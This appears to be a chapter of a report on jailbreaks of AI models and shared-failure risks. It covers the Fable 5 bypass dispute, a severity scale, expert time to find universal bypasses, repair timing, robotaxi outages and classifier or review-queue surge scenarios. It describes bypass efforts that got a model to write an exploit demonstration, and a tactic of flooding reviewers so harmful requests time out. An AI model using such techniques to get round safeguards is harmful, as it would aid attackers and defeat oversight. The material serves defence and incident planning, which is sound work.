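Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Somebody soon claimed publicly to have bypassed its safeguards by prompting alone. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that this was a real bypass. But the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks had lasted only days.

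A separate report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

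On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to a weaker model.

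The repeated-attempt calculation applies to the 99% figure too. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report, so it can't be used to predict how the classifier would do against a new one.

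#### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

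Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read the research at Anthropic's request and reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, which was not a bypass. She also argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

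The administration disagreed. According to CyberScoop, it reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. Officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the bypass, according to a press report, but it was unclear what evidence they had.

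The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained. Its comparison with weaker models is persuasive. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the department that issued the order, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

It is harder to tell what the technique could have obtained. Moussouris says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If a weak model can also find those flaws, finding them is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would have performed on difficult ones. The best test would be to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. If it fails on those, the bypass is minor, even if it worked on easier ones.

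In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the new classifier's false alarms fall on the people who repair software, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's success rate against the technique but not the increase in false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether the added protection justifies them.

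A prepared intermediate response might have helped. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and it could have had a similarly broad block on security-related coding ready to switch on for a few days. Defenders would have disliked the block, but Anthropic could have offered it to officials as a middle option between leaving the bypass open and withdrawing the whole model. It is impossible to know whether officials would have accepted it.

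### Scoring severity

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity bypasses, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | Widely available tools can do the same |
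| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | Many of both | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works within a try or two | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

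Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, the first in cybersecurity and the second in using language models. A bypass could give expert hackers valuable help and still be very awkward to use.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the bypass is worse when combined with others that are still open.

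Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A score can therefore become too high or too low over time. Capability gain falls as other models improve, while discoverability rises sharply if somebody posts the technique online. Developers should record the date and the tools they used for comparison, and score an open bypass again when its capability gain or discoverability changes.

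The scale also leaves room for dispute about the point that divided Anthropic and the government. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing that other models couldn't, so it would probably have scored CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and has an interest in that result. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but someone outside the company should score capability gain, using tasks hard enough to reveal it.

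OpenAI also judges the severity of a bypass by checking first how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, and then whether the model is still competent when it is used. Some bypasses may get an answer only by confusing the model so much that the answer is useless. During Astra's testing, four private organisations found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

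### Measuring expert effort

Anthropic aimed to make bypasses of Fable 5's safeguards either narrow or very hard to find. A universal bypass works across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each. The time experts need to find one is a natural measure of the difficulty.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has published some of the best figures. In an undated talk, the leader of its attack team, Xander Davies, gave three comparisons. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a rough metric, and the figures are approximate:

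| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Two subject areas on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (a narrow set of biological requests) |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also includes the first comparison, as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. Part of that difference may arise because the team used a public technique it already knew on the older model, but presumably had to develop an attack for the newer one. Ten minutes is therefore the time it took to apply a known attack, and the number of known attacks tends to grow.

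Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' deliberate work on safeguards and says more capable models are only slightly harder to bypass. This fits the second comparison, in which only the subject changed and the model stayed the same. A developer that reports five hours for biology should make clear that the figure may not apply to fraud.

Testers have still been able to bypass the safeguards on more recent models within hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that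 AISI found universal bypasses in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific techniques, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The people who took six hours were among the most practised in the world at this work and may have had better access than a criminal would. An ordinary attacker could take far longer, or much less time if somebody else has already published a technique.

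Human hours may become less informative as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Developers search automatically as well. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for universal bypasses in GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the search. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less for Astra than for GPT-5.6.

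The computing needed to find a bypass can be less than the total spent searching. If testers find their first bypass after six hours, the result is six hours, however long they continue. If they stop after 1,000 hours without success, the result is "more than 1,000 hours". A useful report would give the time to the first success at each level of breadth, along with what the testers knew, what feedback they received and whether they were allowed to reuse old techniques.

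### Counting the time until repair

Once an attacker has a working bypass, the damage depends largely on how long it keeps working. Let *F* be the average time attackers need to find a serious bypass after the developer has closed the last one, and let *R* be the average time it remains usable. If only one is open at a time, the share of time during which attackers have a working bypass is

*R* / (*F* + *R*).

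Reliability engineers use the same formula for the share of time a machine spends out of order. If attackers take 30 days to find a bypass (*F*) and defenders take 3 days to repair it (*R*), attackers have a working bypass 9% of the time. Doubling the effort needed to find one, so that *F* = 60, reduces this to 4.8%. Halving the repair time to 1.5 days has the same effect and may be much easier.

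*R* starts when an attacker finds the bypass, which may be long before the developer learns of it. If attackers use a bypass undetected for 27 days and the developer then repairs it in three, *R* is 30 days, and attackers have a working bypass half the time. Cutting the repair from three days to one would hardly help. The developer would do better to improve its monitoring or encourage people to report bypasses. Anthropic now lets researchers submit possible Fable 5 bypasses through the reporting platform HackerOne, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours.

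A repair also has to keep working. OpenAI reran known bypasses against Astra to check that they had not started working again, and tried systematic variations of them. Variations matter because a classifier may learn to recognise the wording in one bypass report without learning what made the technique work.

Repairs made in a hurry tend to be broad, and each adds its own false alarms. Ten repairs that each wrongly block a different 0.5% of harmless requests would together block 5%. The developer should therefore set a date for each emergency repair by which to either narrow it or show that it still justifies its false alarms.

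## Preparing for many failures at the same time

Thousands of people can use the same method to bypass a language model's safeguards because they all face the same ones. Ordinary faults can spread for the same reason. Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software, so if one car can't interpret a situation, others probably can't either, and they all rely on the same team of people for help. A protection that works for one car can therefore fail when hundreds of cars need it in the same hour.

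This happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025. Baidu, the Chinese internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, had what looks like a related failure in Wuhan three months later.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice without taking control, and the car typically then drives on.

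The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services:

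| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 pm | Signals start to fail, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many were caused by dark signals.

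The stops still affected the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension did not immediately clear its cars from the roads.

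Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had overloaded both the workers who advised the cars and the people who answered the phone at once. The city acknowledges that it cannot tell from its records exactly which effects came from the stopped cars and which came from the outage.

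Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's timeline supports his criticism, since the company suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

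Waymo has since enabled its cars to take blackouts into account, so they request fewer confirmations, and has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These changes seem more useful than hiring more people, because they reduce the demand for help. But the first change is specific to blackouts, and an earthquake could produce a different kind of request.

Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company said it could increase remote help when demand rose, but did not say how many extra staff it had hired. A state law passed before the outage gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to ensure that first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds.

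The commission questioned Waymo about the outage, but the figures above come from the company and the city, not the regulator. San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo had argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The city's request is reasonable because the confirmation system had worked in smaller outages but failed in a large one.

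### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm of Apollo Go cars blocking roads. At a briefing the next morning, police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They were still investigating the cause. The widely quoted figure of at least 100 cars came from a traffic officer in a news video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

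Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. A 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

Later accounts of the cause conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. An unnamed industry source quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* thought an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports that a preliminary investigation found that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop so that the engineers could collect data.

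None of these accounts is an official finding. Wuhan's transport authority promised in April to publish its conclusions. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not done so by early September, when the service was running again in some outer districts, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

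Before the public had an explanation for the outage, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The Star reports that an industry-wide review finished in late June and that permitting then gradually resumed.

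In July, China also published its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 driving, which takes effect in July 2027. TechNode notes that it covers remote assistance. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the nearly final draft, the car's onboard system must handle the situation if communication is unstable or remote help fails. That requirement would have been relevant in San Francisco, and in Wuhan too if the cars did lose contact with the servers.

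Shanghai has gone further with its rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect in October. According to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a company must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes and normally needs one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. At the looser ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers, though their job may be more demanding than that of Waymo's 70 operators. A company with five recovery crews could reach one stopped car within 15 minutes, but probably not 100 at once.

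Many of the cars in Wuhan halted in a traffic lane, whatever the cause. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but a hundred can block the roads that recovery crews and ambulances need. Whether stopping is a safe fallback therefore depends partly on how many other vehicles stop at the same time.

### Why a queue lasts longer than the surge

Suppose a company runs 10,000 cars, and each needs human help about once every 20 hours. About 8 requests arrive each minute, and the staff can answer 10. Then a power cut makes each car ask about once every four hours. This is still rare for any one car, but 40 requests now arrive each minute. After 30 minutes, the number waiting is

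(40 − 10) × 30 = 900.

When the power returns, requests fall back to 8 a minute. The staff can reduce the queue by only two a minute, so clearing it takes

900 / (10 − 8) = 450 minutes.

The surge lasts half an hour, but its effects continue for another seven and a half hours. If the staff answer requests in order, a car that sends one at the end of the surge waits 90 minutes.

| Change | Longest queue | Time to clear it afterwards |
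|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 450 minutes |
| Staff can answer 12 requests a minute | 840 | 210 minutes |
| Staff can answer 20 requests a minute | 600 | 50 minutes |
| Half of the requests in the surge need no human | 300 | 150 minutes |
| After 5 minutes, cars handle the extra cases themselves | 150 | 75 minutes |

Adding a few staff barely shortens the queue at its peak but more than halves the recovery time. The last row, in which an early alert is followed by fewer requests, resembles Waymo's changes. This approach keeps the queue shorter than doubling the staff would, provided the cars can handle the extra cases safely.

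Delays can also create new requests, because a stopped car can block others that then ask for help too. Two extra requests a minute would bring the total to 10 a minute. Staff would then only keep pace with new requests, and the queue would never shrink. Smith noticed pictures from San Francisco of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Before Waymo had explained the event, he suggested that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays. He also pointed out that workers might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

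Sorting requests by urgency can protect the people most at risk, although it does not shorten the queue. If one request in 20 is urgent, two urgent requests arrive each minute during the surge, and staff can answer them almost immediately. This works only if the system can recognise urgent requests without human help. For example, a car's software may be unable to distinguish blocking an ambulance from any other stop.

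### Four ways a whole stack could fail at once

A language-model stack can have the same problem when many users share one classifier, one team of reviewers or one fallback model. The four cases below are hypothetical, with invented figures.

#### A faulty classifier update

In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If an update raises that rate to 5%, wrong blocks rise from about 10,000 to 50,000.

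Other parts of the stack may make the damage worse. If the developer suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, an honest customer who used to reach that limit after 2,000 requests now reaches it after 400. Undoing the update would not restore the suspended accounts, so the developer also needs a way to reverse the penalties that the faulty classifier caused.

An update that makes the classifier miss more harmful requests is harder to notice than one that makes it block more legitimate work. Customers complain when a classifier blocks their work, but a person who receives harmful instructions has no reason to complain.

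#### A classifier outage

Suppose a classifier can check 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It goes down for 10 minutes, and the system holds every request until the classifier is working again. By then, 480,000 requests are waiting. The classifier can clear only 200 of them a second while new ones keep arriving, so users face delays for another 40 minutes.

Programs that resend unanswered requests could prolong the delay or overload the classifier again. The developer can reduce this risk by dropping requests that have waited too long and making each program wait a random time before retrying. Dropping an old chat request does little harm if the user has already left. But an agent's request may be part of an unfinished task, so the agent needs to reach a prepared stopping point before the request is dropped.

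A developer that fails open for ordinary chat avoids the queue, but every user then has weaker protection at the same moment.

#### A surge of escalations

Suppose the requests in the queue example come from agents asking people to approve database changes. A classifier starts flagging routine changes, and 40 requests a minute reach reviewers who can answer 10. After half an hour, 900 agents are waiting in the middle of their tasks.

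With the ten-minute limit from the earlier database example, an agent that gets no reply in time undoes its current batch and stops. The reviewers then answer about 400 of the 1,200 requests from the surge, and the other 800 tasks stop without an answer. This still disrupts customers' work, but few of them will be left with a partly changed database.

The system should never approve an action automatically because its review timed out. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the reviewers with borderline requests and wait for the harmful one to time out. Reviewers may also start approving requests without reading them properly when the queue gets long, which would make escalation a much weaker safeguard.

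#### Too many users on one weaker model

Suppose a main model receives 1,000 requests a second and its safeguards reroute 5% of them, or 50 a second, to a weaker model. The weaker model already receives 300 requests a second from its own customers and can handle 400 in total. If a faulty update triples the rerouted share, the weaker model receives 450 requests a second, and its own customers have to wait along with the rerouted users.

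The developer could limit rerouted traffic to 100 requests a second and pause the rest with a clear message. This keeps the fault from spreading, but some users lose their fallback when they need it. If the main model became unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026, the weaker model might receive 1,300 requests a second, more than three times its capacity. Few developers will keep enough idle equipment to handle that load, so they need to decide in advance which users and tasks come first.

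### What to do before the surge

1. Release each change to a small group first. If the group sends 1% of a million requests, a normal classifier will wrongly block about 100 of its 10,000 requests. A rise to 130 would be about three standard deviations above normal, enough to justify stopping the release. But with only 10 harmful requests per million, the group will probably send none at all. The developer therefore has to run labelled harmful requests through the new version before each wider release. It should also avoid changing several safeguards together, as a single edit to a shared written policy can do.

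2. Keep the previous version ready to run. Going back should take one tested command, with an automatic trigger if blocks rise sharply. The developer may need to restore a probe and the model it reads together. It should also check which emergency repairs the old version lacks, because going back could reopen a bypass that attackers already know.

3. Reserve capacity for the recovery as well as the surge. In the queue example, raising the staff's capacity from 10 answers a minute to 12 saved four hours. The developer shouldn't count the same people several times. If 10 employees are the reviewers, the incident team and the contact for worried customers, one event can use up all three kinds of help, much as the power cut overloaded both Waymo's remote workers and its hotline.

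4. Give every request for human help a fallback that needs no answer. It has to remain safe when many agents use it together. An undo script that works for one agent might overload the database if 800 agents run it in the same minute, so the developer may need to run the scripts in small groups.

5. Rehearse at full load. A test with a quarter of the surge would send the staff 10 requests a minute, exactly what they can handle on average, and would show almost none of the problem. Koopman recommended that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A language-model developer can replay recorded traffic through a separate copy of the stack, switch off a classifier, and send the reviewers a realistic number of practice cases.

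The rehearsal should simulate the loss of anything the real event might disable, such as the login system, the alert system or the reviewers' access to the model. It should continue until the queue is empty, because recovery may take far longer than the surge. Useful measurements include the longest wait, the number of tasks that stopped in a safe state, and the time taken to restore the previous version.

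People need to practice handling many failures at once, too. In September, confusion delayed OpenAI's staff when they had only one training run to deal with. With hundreds of agents, they would also have to decide which to stop first.

Rehearsal results go out of date as a service grows. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to update their emergency plans whenever they add cars or expand their service areas. A language-model developer could repeat the rehearsal whenever its traffic doubles or it gives agents a new kind of action that needs human approval.
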